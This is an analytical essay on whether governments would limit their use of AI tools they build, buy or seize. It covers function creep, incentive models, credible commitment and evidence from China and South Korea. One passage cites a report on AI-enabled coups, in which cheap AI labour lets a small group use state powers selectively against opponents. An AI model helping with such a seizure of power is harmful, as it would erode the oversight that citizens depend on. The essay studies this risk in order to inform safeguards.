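# Would a government refrain from using AI tools it has seized or built for its own purposes?

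## What it would mean for a government to refrain

Governments use artificial intelligence (AI) to examine other AI systems for dangers, run military networks and sort through records about the people they govern. Many proposals for governing AI would give governments more AI, and more powerful kinds, through a public laboratory, a state share in the leading companies, or custody of systems too dangerous for anyone else to hold. Such proposals assume that the state will use what it receives only for the stated purpose. Long before AI, people doubted that governments would limit their use of wiretaps, censuses and police databases in this way, since each works as well for a second purpose as for the first.

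A tool's mandate is the purpose for which a law authorised the government to use it, or for which the government publicly promised to use it. A government refrains when it leaves the tool unused outside that mandate even though using it would serve those in power. A ministry that never opens a system because nobody there knows how it works has not refrained, and its inactivity doesn't show what it would do with a system that could win an election.

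### How a state comes to hold an AI tool

A state can build its own AI system, as Italy's Five Star Movement proposed in September 2026. Its programme demanded state-run AI to free public institutions from the influence of large technology companies. Il Foglio's *Governments are no longer Big Tech's worst nightmare* (2026) objected that the slogan of state-run AI conflates having the state create and manage models with keeping national data secure under national control, which private firms could also do. This distinction matters for restraint because a state that builds its own model has no supplier who might refuse a use.

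When a government buys AI tools, the supplier can set conditions. On 1 May 2026 the US Defense Department announced agreements with seven companies, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, to run AI on its classified networks. Noury (2026), in *Pentagon freezes out Anthropic as it signs deals with AI rivals*, gives the agreed scope as "lawful operational use". This is close to "all lawful purposes", a term that lets a government use a model for anything the law permits, without further limits set by the supplier. According to Newsmax's *Pentagon Makes Deals With 7 Tech Firms for AI on Classified Systems* (2026), at least one of the contracts also calls for human oversight of missions in which the AI acts autonomously or semi-autonomously, and for use consistent with civil liberties.

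A buyer can also ask for a model that refuses less often. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle 2026) reports on records, released through a lawsuit, in which the military sought a tool with "minimal refusal rates". There are innocent reasons to want one, since army engineers have little use for a model that refuses every question about explosives. But refusals trained into a model also limit its use without any official's cooperation, so a buyer who has them removed needs another source of restraint.

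Early access gives the government a model before customers get it. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a testing office in the US Commerce Department that has since been renamed, signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Evaluators from across government may take part. Developers often provide versions with the safeguards reduced or removed so that testers can see what the model could do if misused, which means the government temporarily has a more permissive model than any customer will get.

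The White House's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), created another way for the government to get access to AI models. Developers of certain frontier models, which are among the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, may choose to give the government access up to 30 days before they release the models to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, after classified tests of their ability to carry out cyber operations. The agency also breaks into foreign networks, so its director judges how dangerous these models are while running an organisation that has uses for them.

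A government can also compel a supplier. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, ordered the developer Anthropic not to give foreign nationals its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 without a licence. Business Standard's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* reports that the letter threatened criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic could not block only foreign nationals at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone. The letter rested on export-control law, and Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* calls it novel to treat access to a model as an export. The order deprived others of the models without giving the government a copy. By mid-July, though, Constantin (2026) was reporting in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* that the administration dictated which companies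 could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

Ten days before the letter, the executive order had said that nothing in its section on frontier models authorised mandatory licensing of new models. The letter did not breach that sentence, because it drew on a different law. The sentence covered only that section of the order and was not a promise by the whole government.

Nationalisation transfers a company, or control over it, to the state, and a minority stake usually falls well short of that. The US government took 10 per cent of the chipmaker Intel in 2025, a holding worth more than $50 billion eight months later (Malay Mail, 2026). *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stan, 2026) reports that President Donald Trump has since said of stakes in the two companies, "I might. Maybe I could do that". *IA, ora le azioni in Borsa fanno gola a Donald Trump* (TGCOM24)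 reports that he flatly rejected nationalising the leading laboratories in the same interview. A 10 per cent stake would not give the government a copy of a company's model, but it would give the company a reason to keep an important shareholder content.

That leaves confiscation. In October 2026 Malaysian customs officers intercepted a shipment of 30 servers with advanced AI chips, worth about $12.2 million, which the senders had declared as electric components, according to the Associated Press' *Malaysia seizes servers with advanced AI chips suspected of violating export controls* (2026). The seized hardware is useful only to someone who has a model to run on it.

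So it matters what the state would physically hold under a given proposal. A state that has a model's weights, the file of numbers that makes up the trained system, can run the model anywhere with enough chips, without outsiders knowing. If it has only an account on a supplier's servers, it loses access when the supplier closes the account.

### Four ways of failing to refrain

In a hypothetical case, a state holds a model that links every citizen's tax, bank, travel, telephone and medical records, and has a mandate to use it to find foreign spies. The model does this well by detecting combinations of payments, journeys and calls that no clerk would have connected. The state could use the same capability to identify a newspaper's source, or opposition party donors who have something to hide.

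A government most clearly fails to refrain when it secretly uses an AI tool outside the mandate, without any change in the law. For example, a security service officer might run the name of a journalist who has embarrassed the minister through the tool and record the search as an espionage inquiry.

Now suppose that the legislature openly widens the mandate from spies to terrorists, then to organised crime, then to tax evasion and false benefit claims. This is function creep, the spread of a tool or data set from its first purpose to others. *The concept of function creep* (Koops, 2021) defines it more exactly as an "imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable change" in what a data-processing system properly does. Each step is small and has a decent argument behind it, but at the end the state has a general instrument for policing its population, and no legislator ever voted on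 whether to have one. Koops thinks the term is useful because it helps people notice that a seemingly gradual change has altered the kind of thing they are dealing with, and that the change should be debated.

A new use counts here as a failure to refrain even if a public vote has brought it within the mandate, because the measure is the mandate under which the state first obtained the tool. People relied on that original mandate when they agreed to the tool. Widening it can be democratic, and even wise, and still prove the original assurance wrong. Citizens can also consent to the widening themselves. *The many dangers of AI in state hands*, an opinion piece from GIS Reports, describes a hypothetical government chatbot that helps people with their tax returns, to which they gradually link their bank accounts and employment records because it saves them trouble.

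An essay from the AI Now Institute criticizes writers for treating function creep as an exception. It argues that the possibility of adding functions is a core feature of algorithmic systems and that repurposing is how they normally operate. How often repurposing happens has to be established from the record of earlier tools, because the design of these systems cannot settle it. If the claim is right, the burden of proof falls on anyone who promises that a tool will be used only for its original purpose.

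Self-exemption means that a rule-maker excludes its own agencies from a rule that binds others. In the invented state, the legislature forbids combining medical with financial records but exempts the security service. GIS Reports argues that AI is more open to abuse in government hands mainly because politicians can exempt themselves from laws that apply to citizens and companies, and can suspend basic liberties in an emergency. Governments do have the power to exempt themselves, but that does not show how often they misuse it. Some exemptions are sensible, such as letting police officers carry weapons that others may not, and the test is whether another rule replaces the one removed.

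Finally, a state may use what it forbids to others. Suppose the legislature bans private record-linking models as too dangerous and sends officials to collect the companies' copies for destruction, but the security service uses the best of them instead. The service needs no exemption from the ban, which covers only private parties, but it has ignored the order to destroy the models.

One remedy will not cover all of this. An inspector with access to the search logs might well catch the officer who looked up the journalist, but would have no violation to report if the legislature had openly voted to widen the tool's use.

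### Who the government is

"The government" in the question is many people, who want different things and face different risks. In the invented state, they include the president who made the promise, the security service that runs the model, a night-shift analyst who wants to look up a former wife, and whoever wins the next election. The president may be sincere about the promise and still not know what the analyst is doing.

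Real governments are no more unified. People close to the matter told The Irish Times that in June 2026 agencies inside the Commerce Department had tested Anthropic's Fable and approved it for launch (*Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models*, 2026). Days later the same department imposed the controls that took it off the market. Officials also disagree about ownership. Asked in September whether the state should take stakes in AI companies, the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, answered "I hope not", according to BOL News' *Pentagon's Emil Michael urges Trump administration to reject government stakes in AI*. About two weeks later the president did not rule out such stakes.

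Restraint is hardest to guarantee among successors, because a model and its data outlast the people who made the promise. If, hypothetically, there is a 95 per cent chance each year that everybody with access keeps to the mandate, and the years are independent, the chance that they all do so for 20 years is 0.95^20, or about 36 per cent. Real years are not independent, and the odds improve because good habits and safeguards carry over from one year to the next. Even so, a forecast that covers only the present leadership leaves out most of the relevant period.

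### Why lawful use is not enough

A government can obey the law and still fail to refrain from using AI for its own ends, in part because it often decides what the law means. In the contract dispute with Anthropic, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wanted the company to allow any use that the Pentagon deemed lawful, as Newsmax reported. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that existing law has gaps, and The Decoder's *Eight tech giants sign Pentagon deals to build an "AI-first fighting force"* gives his example of mass surveillance using commercial data sets. A law that restricts what data an agency may collect for itself may not mention what it can buy, and once a model can combine the purchased data, the result may be much the same.

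A respectable counterargument is that elected legislators should decide what an army may do, and that a company that writes its own limits into a contract puts its judgement in place of theirs. But this concerns who should set the limits, and the limits in force may still be too loose to hold anyone back.

In the invented state, the security service's lawyers might decide that "foreign spies" includes anyone who may unknowingly be in contact with a spy. That would include every citizen who has met a diplomat, and therefore most of the leading opposition politicians. Every search would be legal. Motive is no better a test than legality, because a government also benefits from catching a real spy, and outsiders cannot know an official's motives.

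The mandate is the better yardstick because people can read it, provided it is specific enough that a violation would be clear. "Lawful operational use" is too broad, since it rules out only what is already illegal. The mandate of the Commerce Department's testing office is reasonably specific. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the page that carries the office's new name, lists evaluations focused on demonstrable risks such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, so an outsider could recognise that a search for tax evaders falls outside that work.

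### The six checks

Whether a particular government would refrain from using a particular tool depends on the answers to six questions. The answers will differ for the leaders, the agency, the individual official and the successor, so each question needs to be answered separately for each of them.

1. What does the holder gain and risk? In the invented state the president stands to learn a rival's plans and risks a scandal. The analyst satisfies a private curiosity and risks a job.

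2. What does AI change? A security service that wanted a file on every critic once needed thousands of clerks, any of whom might talk. The check asks which of these old brakes the model removes, and whether it adds new ones, such as an automatic record of every search.

3. Which rules bind it? The answer lies in the definitions and exceptions of a law more than in its title: whom it covers, what it leaves out for national security, and who has the last word on its meaning.

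4. What did it do with earlier tools? GIS Reports says that governments rarely surrender new instruments of control, but offers no cases. This check asks for them, from the same agencies where possible, and for the cases that point the other way.

5. Can anyone detect and stop misuse? That is the work of an oversight body, meaning a court, legislature, inspector or board with power to examine how an agency uses a tool. Seeing and stopping are separate powers, and a body may have one without the other. Secrecy weakens both. Tucker (2026), in *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors*, found that many details of the process that the US government was setting up with AI companies remained confidential in August 2026.

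6. Can the holder remove the limits alone? A credible commitment is a promise others can rely on because breaking it would be costly or impossible for the one who made it. The June executive order is a weak one by this standard: it states that it creates no right that anyone can enforce against the United States, and a president can revoke an order with another order.

One bad answer can cancel several good ones, so the answers cannot be added up into a score. If the invented state has a strict statute and an energetic inspector, but only the security service keeps the search logs and it can edit them, the inspector will see only what the service leaves in them.

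## Weighing what a government gains and risks by using the tool

Economists have a standard way of describing someone who is tempted to break a rule. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, assumed that people commit an offence if they expect more from it than from spending the same time and resources on something else. On this view offenders have the same basic motives as everyone else, and differ in their benefits and costs. The same reasoning works for a government with an AI tool. The holder uses the tool outside its mandate when

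B > pC + D

B is what the holder gains, p is the chance that someone exposes the use, and C is the penalty if that happens. D covers the drawbacks that arise whether or not anyone finds out, such as staff time or a bad conscience. The decision depends on the holder's own estimate of each. An official who wrongly believes that the system keeps no log will act as if p were close to zero.

In the invented state, the director of the security service is considering using the spy-finding model for a search on the leader of the opposition. Suppose, for illustration, that the search is worth 10 to the director, the chance of exposure is 0.2, the loss from exposure is 40 and other losses come to 1. The expected loss is 0.2 × 40 + 1 = 9, which is less than 10, so the director runs the search. If an inspector then gets a separate copy of the search logs and the chance of exposure rises to 0.5, the expected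 loss becomes 21 and the director refrains. After a bombing in the capital, the search becomes worth 25 because it might give a hint about who helped the bombers. That is more than 21, so the director runs it.

The director is indifferent between using the tool and refraining when the chance of exposure is (B − D)/C, which is 22.5 per cent before the bomb and 60 per cent after it. An inspector who finds half of all improper searches would therefore deter the director in quiet times but not in an emergency.

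In this formula, doubling p has the same effect as doubling C, but real offenders may respond more to one than the other. Becker noted that people with experience of the courts generally think the probability of conviction deters offenders more than the severity of the punishment, although no prominent theory explained why. If officials respond the same way, better inspection will deter them more than longer prison sentences.

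C also has to be a loss to the person who decides. When a court orders a ministry to pay damages, taxpayers pay, and the minister loses nothing unless the case loses them votes or ends their career. The president may also benefit from a search for which only the analyst goes to prison.

### Rivals, attacks and secrecy

Rivalry between states is one of the strongest forces behind B. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that states put their own strength first because there is no authority above them and they cannot count on anyone's help. A simple game shows how this can prevent restraint that both sides want. Two rival states each decide whether to hold back a military AI system. If both hold back, each gets 3. If both go ahead, each gets 1. If only one goes ahead, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each state does better by going ahead whatever its rival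 does, so both go ahead and get 1 instead of 3.

An agreement would solve the problem if each side could check that the other was keeping to it. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't* argues that they cannot do this with AI, because nobody can inspect a model the way inspectors examine a nuclear plant. But it also identifies limits worth keeping whatever the rival does. A military that lets its own systems escalate a conflict without human authorisation endangers itself first, so it has a reason to require that authorisation even if its enemy does not. The payoffs in the game do not describe every use of AI, and someone who invokes the race has to show that they apply to the use in question.

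Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, criticises governments' use of the race argument to justify dropping safeguards. Dropping them makes sense only if the resulting lead lasts, and Abiri points out that the performance gap between US and Chinese systems fell from nine to two per cent in thirteen months. Hendrycks and colleagues expect rivals to respond to a bid for AI dominance with sabotage, from cyberattacks to strikes on data centres, which would raise C for any project that other states can see.

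Searching a journalist's phone records doesn't help a government keep up with a foreign rival, so the race doesn't make such a search more useful. The race matters for domestic uses like this mainly because it leads to the tool being built, and because officials in a hurry may waive the checks that would have caught the search.

Fear of a missed attack bears more directly on domestic use. Part of B is the blame that an official avoids by having looked everywhere. McGraw, Todorov and Kunreuther (2011), in *A policy maker's dilemma*, asked 111 Princeton students how much they would blame the government for failing to stop various terrorist attacks and, at the end of the session, how likely each attack was. On a scale from 0 to 6, the students rated blame at 3.5 for a hijacked aircraft and 2.9 for a truck bomb, although they thought the truck bomb was more likely. Each student's ratings of blame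 and likelihood were almost uncorrelated (0.06 to 0.09). In further experiments, pointing out how likely an attack was changed how much people wanted to spend on preventing it, but not how much they blamed the government once they believed the attack had happened.

The experiments suggest that officials can expect blame for missing even a very unlikely plot. But the participants were students judging imaginary attacks, and McGraw and colleagues did not ask how much participants would blame the government for spying on innocent people. The best reason to believe that officials get less blame for overreach is that everyone sees a bombing, whereas almost nobody sees an improper search. President Barack Obama described the pressure to prevent attacks at a press conference in December 2013. If something slips through, he told reporters, the next day's question is "why didn't you catch that", according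 to a transcript published by the legal site Lawfare.

An agency under this pressure tends to ask for more access than the public's safety requires. Dragu (2011), in *Is There a Trade-off between Security and Liberty?*, modelled the contest between a counterterrorism agency and a terrorist organisation, and found that the agency always prefers less privacy protection, even when this makes the country less safe. Legislators also rely on the agency's expertise when they set the level of protection.

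On the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, a writer with experience in the US Justice Department defended politicians' incentives, arguing that the public cares about both safety and liberty and that politicians therefore have good reason to look for a balance. In the writer's view, the hard part is judging how serious the threat is. But an honest overestimate of the threat raises B just as a cynical one does, and the agency that reports the threat is usually the one that wants the tool.

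Secrecy lowers p. An improper search can hurt anyone's career only if someone notices it, tells an outsider, and persuades the outsider to act. If those chances are 0.8, 0.5 and 0.5, p is their product, 0.2. Classifying the tool lowers all three chances because fewer people see the logs, those who do may go to prison for talking, and a judge or reporter who hears the story has trouble checking it.

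### After the emergency

In the worked example, the bomb changed the director's decision by raising B. The search may not stop when B falls again, for reasons the economic historian Robert Higgs gave in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987). According to Econlib's summary of his argument, the US federal government grew in the twentieth century mainly through the First World War, the Great Depression and the Second World War. It gave up much of the added power after each crisis but never returned to its earlier level, which Higgs called a ratchet effect. Econlib gives the growth of federal surveillance after the attacks of 11 September 2001 as another example.

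The ratchet depends on people who push for it. Mercatus Center's *The Political Economy of Crisis Opportunism* describes opportunists inside and outside the state who use each phase of a crisis to advance their own plans. In the invented state, the opportunists might be a company that sells record-linking software and a deputy director who has wanted the extra searches for years.

Under this inequality, a temporary emergency can have a permanent effect. Suppose that after the bomb the legislature legalises some of the extra searches, so that the director's loss from exposure falls from 40 to 15. When calm returns and B falls back to 10, the expected loss is 0.5 × 15 + 1 = 8.5. The director keeps searching, although the same gain and inspector led to restraint before the bomb.

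Higgs's evidence mainly concerns the overall growth of one country's government through three enormous crises, so it is weak evidence of how often a particular emergency power survives. Higgs also did not think such growth was automatic. According to a Mercatus Center essay on the book, a crisis alone is not enough to expand government permanently, and much depends on whether the ideas of the time favour or resist the expansion. One useful question about a particular government is therefore whether an influential party or movement would campaign to end the emergency powers.

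### Leaders who need few supporters

The penalty for exposure depends on whom the leader has to keep happy. In selectorate theory, a theory of how leaders stay in office, the selectorate is everyone with an institutional say in choosing the leader, and the winning coalition is the smallest set of people whose support the leader needs to remain in power (Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, 2020, *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders*). The coalition may contain millions of voters in a democracy, but it may be a dozen generals in a military dictatorship.

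A leader has to give coalition members just enough that they would not do better by defecting to a rival, as a speaker explains in Harvard Growth Lab's *Political Favoritism and Regime Stability*. With 1,000 units to spend and ten generals to satisfy, the leader can pay each general 100. With ten million voters, equal payments would be worth almost nothing, so spending on roads, courts and other things that benefit everybody is more effective. Political scientists have disputed some of the statistical tests of this theory. Its proponents conceded a flaw in how they handled other variables but maintain that coalition size predicts what governments provide.

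For a leader who depends on ten generals, a tool that shows which of them is wavering is extremely valuable. The public cannot remove this leader, so its anger at the tool's use matters little. B is therefore high and C is low. A democratic leader who needs millions of votes has more to fear from exposure, provided it happens before the vote, but is still tempted to use the tool because the opposition might really win.

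Bueno de Mesquita and Smith, in *Political Survival and Endogenous Institutional Change*, find that leaders threatened by revolution may restrict freedom of assembly and information so that opponents cannot organise, or may offer the public more to appease it. Their choice depends partly on where the government gets its revenue. Melnick, Smith and Bueno de Mesquita (2023), in *Political Life Cycles*, find that freedoms shrink significantly the longer a leader stays in power, though this effect is smaller than that of coalition size. A promise a leader makes in the first year of office is therefore weak evidence of what that leader will do many years later.

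### Small risks over many years

A risk that looks tolerable for one year can be large over the life of a tool. Suppose the chance of misuse is 3 per cent each year, regardless of what happened in earlier years. The chance of at least one misuse in 20 years is then 1 − 0.97^20, or about 46 per cent. If a second agency receives its own copy, with the same, independent risk, the chance rises to about 70 per cent.

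Real years are not independent, since good habits and safeguards persist. Suppose instead that the 3 per cent is an average over two equally likely kinds of government, one that never misuses the tool and one that has a 6 per cent chance of doing so each year. If the same government stays for all 20 years, the chance of at least one misuse falls to about 35 per cent. In the extreme case, where the first year's outcome repeats every year, the chance is only 3 per cent.

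When years resemble each other, misuse is less likely to begin, but this is less reassuring than it looks because misuse lasts longer once it has begun. In the extreme case, it lasts all 20 years. The expected number of years with misuse is 0.6 in all of these cases (20 × 0.03).

Elections and coups can break this continuity by bringing in a holder with a different B and a different conscience. If one four-year government has an annual risk of 10 per cent and all the others stay at 3 per cent, the risk over 20 years is about 60 per cent, assuming the years are independent. People often notice this only when power changes hands. Two weeks after Donald Trump's election in 2016, the law professor Jack Goldsmith described the alarm in the press and on social media as the counterpart of the panic that follows a terrorist attack (*Libertarian Panic, Unlawful Action, and the Trump Presidency*, 2016).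 The alarm may have been exaggerated, but before building a tool, a government should consider how a successor might use it.

### Promises the ruler can break

A government that wants people to accept a powerful tool has to convince them that it will refrain from using it for its own purposes, even in years when B is high. But a ruler strong enough to make that promise may also be strong enough to break it. *Constitutions and Commitment* (North and Weingast, 1989) examines this problem in seventeenth-century England, where the promise concerned money.

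In 1617 James I borrowed about £100,000 in London for one year at 10 per cent interest. When the year was up he paid the interest but refused to repay the principal, and demanded that the lenders renew the loan. No court or assembly could stop the Crown when it then paid no interest for several years, cut the rate to 8 per cent without asking the lenders, and delayed repaying the principal until 1628.

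North and Weingast argue that a ruler can make his promises believable by building a reputation for keeping them or by accepting rules that do not allow him to break them. They found that reputation was seldom enough. A king has a reason to pay his debts, since he can then borrow again, but if he may lose his throne in a war this year, he has little use for good credit ten years from now.

The same thing can happen to the director of the security service. In the version of the example with the inspector, p is 0.5 and B is 10. Suppose the penalty of 40 would arrive two years after the search. A director who discounts the future at 10 per cent a year values that penalty at 40/1.1², or about 33, and refrains. A director who fears losing office within months might discount at 50 per cent a year. The penalty then counts as 40/1.5², or about 18, and the expected cost is 9.9, which is less than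 B, so the director goes ahead with the search.

After James II lost the throne in the Glorious Revolution of 1688, Parliament required the Crown to get its consent before changing taxes or the terms of a loan. Parliament could also audit spending, and the king could no longer dismiss judges at will. Wealthy people, who would lose most from a default, had representatives who could veto one. Government debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697, which North and Weingast take as evidence that lenders trusted the new arrangements.

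Parliament's motives were no better than the king's, so its restraint needs explaining. North and Weingast point to the independent courts, the Crown's remaining share of power, and the destruction in 1641 of the administrative apparatus the Crown had used to enforce its encroachments on property. With that apparatus gone, neither king nor Parliament could misuse it, and many people would have opposed even a modest replacement because it could grow. A model that links every citizen's records is an apparatus of this kind, and once it is running, a successor government can use it without having to overcome opposition to building it.

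Historians and economists still dispute how much the revolution of 1688 changed. In *Constitutions and Commitment*, a reply to the earlier paper of that name, Sussman and Yafeh (2004) show that the risk premium on British government debt stayed high and even rose in the decades after the revolution. British interest rates also moved with Dutch ones, so falling rates in Britain are weak evidence that its new institutions had reassured lenders.

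Cox (2012), in *Was the Glorious Revolution a Constitutional Watershed?*, accepts that many of the revolution's famous reforms had precedents, but argues that the real change was the short time limits Parliament put on the king's money. Parliament granted William III the customs revenue for six months, then another six months, then a year, so he always faced a date on which he would lose over a fifth of his income unless he reached a new deal. Cox calculates that the threat to end time-limited taxes was worth about 7 per cent of annual revenue under James II and 69 per cent under William. By 1700 tax receipts were three times their pre-revolution average.

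The objection about interest rates weakens Cox's account less than the original, because Cox's rests on what Parliament could withhold rather than on how safe lenders felt. It also gives a more useful test for a modern promise. A government's declaration that it will respect a mandate is worth less than an arrangement under which it loses something it needs by a fixed date unless others agree to renew it. Even that arrangement works only if the others are willing to refuse, and a legislature that the president's party controls may never use its veto.

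### When a government gains by binding itself

Restraint can also benefit those in power. Limits on the English Crown, for example, helped it borrow enough to fight France. The worked example can include such a benefit. With p at 0.2, the freedom to run the improper search is worth 10 − 9 = 1 to the director in a quiet year and 25 − 9 = 16 in an emergency. If the chance of an emergency is 10 per cent, that freedom is worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 16 = 2.5 on average. If the president values it in the same way, and giving it up would bring more than 2.5 in trust and cooperation, the president should give it up today.

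After the bomb has gone off, however, the same president would give up as much as 16 to regain that freedom. People who foresee this will trust the president only if the president cannot regain it. So a credible commitment can be worth more to a government than a sincere promise, and a government that would benefit from such a commitment may be unable to make one.

Legal limits may even help a government do what it wanted the tool for. *The Rule of Law in the Fight against Terrorism* (Dragu and Polborn, 2015) models an executive whom voters reward for preventing attacks. In the model, stronger pressure from voters always increases security when explicit legal limits apply, and the executive prevents terrorism more effectively with some limits than with complete discretion. Discretion can backfire, for example, by alienating communities whose members might otherwise report a plot. Dragu and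 Polborn conclude that officials who ask for discretionary powers should have to show that these powers bring the promised security. Their result comes from a model, so it shows that limits can improve security, but not how often they do.

The comparison with England is also weak in one respect, because citizens have less leverage than the Crown's lenders did. Lenders could refuse the next loan, which gave the Crown a reason to keep its promises to them, but a citizen whose tax, bank and travel records are already in the database has little left to withhold. A government is more likely to benefit from binding itself where it still needs something that others can withhold, such as an ally's intelligence, a supplier's next model or the labour of engineers who could work elsewhere.

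### Officials who do not calculate

The inequality leaves out people who don't weigh gains against risks. Many officials follow the law because they think that is their job, and would not calculate whether an illegal search was worthwhile. If their conscience were counted under D, D could be made as large as one likes, and the inequality would be consistent with every possible decision and so couldn't predict any. It is better to treat professional norms as a separate reason for restraint, and to look for evidence that they hold under pressure.

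In 2004 Goldsmith headed the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, whose opinions tell the US executive what it may lawfully do. That spring he told the White House that the department could not support the legality of an important counterterrorism initiative. According to the Los Angeles Times (2007), the vice-president's counsel, David Addington, replied that if Goldsmith ruled that way, the blood of the people killed in the next attack would be "on your hands". Government Executive's *Principle and Peril* (2007) reports that Goldsmith later said people would have judged him a fool, not a man of principle, if another attack had followed from his legal advice.

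In the same story, officials did weigh gains against risks. Goldsmith describes an administration under "twin pressures", which Mehmood's *Jack Goldsmith* explains as the fear of failing to prevent another attack and the fear of going too far and having to answer for it in court. In the inequality, the first fear is part of B and the second is pC. Outsiders help sustain the second fear. In a later book, Goldsmith called the lawsuits, disclosure requests and public criticism aimed at the presidency "very healthy", according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Power and Constraint*.

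In June 2004 Goldsmith withdrew the office's memos on the interrogation of prisoners and resigned on the same day. Harvard Law School's *The Compliance Man* says he timed it so that if the White House reversed the withdrawal, it would look as though he had resigned in protest. He could make a reversal embarrassing, but the president would choose the next head of the office.

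## Allowing for what AI changes

Jack Goldsmith could obstruct the White House because it needed a legal opinion and only a person could write one. Older surveillance tools also depended on people to install wiretaps, transcribe calls and maintain files, and AI can now do much of that work.

Past misuse of tools such as wiretaps is a better guide to how a government would use AI than past restraint. A government that misused a wiretap, despite the expense and the number of people who knew, would have at least as much reason to misuse a cheaper tool that fewer people know about. But a government that left a wiretap unused may have had too few clerks or feared a leak, and neither reason need apply to AI. The exception is restraint that came from something AI doesn't change, such as a court that could punish the people responsible.

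### Watching everyone becomes affordable

Suppose the invented state has 10 million citizens and an analyst needs half an hour to read the file on each. Reading them all would take 5 million hours, or a year's work for about 2,800 analysts. If a model can read each file for one cent, the whole job costs $100,000. The legislature may never have limited how many files the security service could open, because the cost of analysts' salaries already limited it.

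Governments often have legal powers that they do not fully use because they lack staff, according to *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by the research organisation Forethought on how a small group might seize power with AI. Cheap AI labour would let a leader use these legal powers fully, and use them selectively against opponents.

The best evidence that governments buy AI for political control, and that it works, comes from China. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) compares government procurement contracts with 9,267 protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020, taken from GDELT, a database that extracts events from news reports. Of the nearly three million contracts, 28,023 were between public security agencies and facial-recognition firms. One police department in Heilongjiang Province ordered a system to cover at least 30 million people.

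They then followed each prefecture, an administrative area below the province, over time. When unrest rose by one standard deviation, police purchases of facial recognition rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. That is roughly 0.7 extra contracts after 18 extra incidents, compared with an average of 1.7 contracts per prefecture each quarter. Purchases were only slightly higher just before the unrest.

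Some third factor, such as fast economic change, might cause both protests and purchases. To rule this out, Beraja and colleagues used the weather. On a day with unrest elsewhere in China, local thunder or rain affects whether people come out to protest, but has no obvious connection with a police budget. Unrest predicted from the weather raised purchases by about 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations. The police also bought more cameras after unrest. A year after buying the AI, they were hiring fewer officers, and more of the new ones worked at desks.

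The effect of the purchases on unrest is harder to establish, because the police buy most where they expect trouble. Beraja and colleagues therefore compared places with larger and smaller stocks of police AI during weather that favoured unrest. An extra standard deviation of AI cut the effect of such weather on unrest by about a quarter, and an extra standard deviation of AI and cameras combined cut it by about half. AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, made no detectable difference.

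The second finding is the weaker of the two. Unlike the weather, the stock of AI was something police forces could control, and a force that buys a lot of it may discourage protest in other ways too. Beraja and colleagues checked whether past unrest or police hiring explained the result, and neither did. In the simplest version of the test, though, the effect is statistically significant only at the 10 per cent level. The weather-based estimate for purchases is also somewhat unstable because the method splits the data at random. The median estimate over 100 splits was 0.24.

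A Chinese police force that suppresses protests with facial recognition is probably acting within its mandate, since the state presumably bought the system for that. The study by Beraja and colleagues is therefore not evidence that governments break promises about how they will use AI. It does show that officials turn to such tools after unrest and that the tools probably work as they hoped, so any government that fears its own public would be tempted to use them. The researchers do not think that China's stability rests mainly on AI, and their data cover one narrow kind of AI in the 2010s.

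### Fewer people who can refuse

People inside an agency can restrain it by talking to reporters or refusing to take part. Suppose each person who knows about an improper programme has a 0.5 per cent chance of telling a reporter, and each decides independently. The chance that at least one talks is over 99 per cent if 1,000 people know, but about 5 per cent if ten people know.

The value of refusal is harder to quantify, but South Korea is a well-documented case. At 22:27 on 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law. He sent soldiers to the National Election Commission, and soldiers and police to the National Assembly, which had the constitutional right to demand that he lift martial law. *The Professional Duty to Resist Unlawful Orders* (Won, 2025) reports that the helicopters taking soldiers to the Assembly needed permission from Colonel Kim Moon-sang to cross Seoul's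 airspace, and that he refused three times because nobody would give him a clear reason for the flight. The helicopters reached the Assembly at 23:40, about 40 minutes late, and at 01:02 the lawmakers inside voted to end martial law.

Military lawyers refused too. When the head of counterintelligence ordered troops to seize the election commission's servers, his legal director and all six of her colleagues objected that this would be illegal, Won writes. The servers stayed where they were, and a lawmaker in The Korea Times (2024) credited the soldiers' passive resistance. But the troops did enter the building and take the phones of staff on duty, according to the Constitutional Court's verdict in Korea Pro's *Full text* (2025).

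Some of the refusals look less certain than they did. Colonel Cho Sung-hyun received a medal for telling troops not to cross the bridge to the island where the Assembly stands. In August 2026 special prosecutors charged him with taking part in the insurrection, although an earlier special prosecutor had accepted that he resisted or refused his orders (The Asia Business Daily, *Do Not Cross Seogang Bridge*). The new prosecutors say that Cho told units at 23:17 to take batons to the Assembly, and that he did not order a withdrawal when he heard at 00:43 that they had to drag lawmakers out (Segye Ilbo, *“서강대교 넘지마라” 조성현 대령 결국 재판행…내란 혐의*). The prosecutors think he changed course only after the vote. Cho denies the charges.

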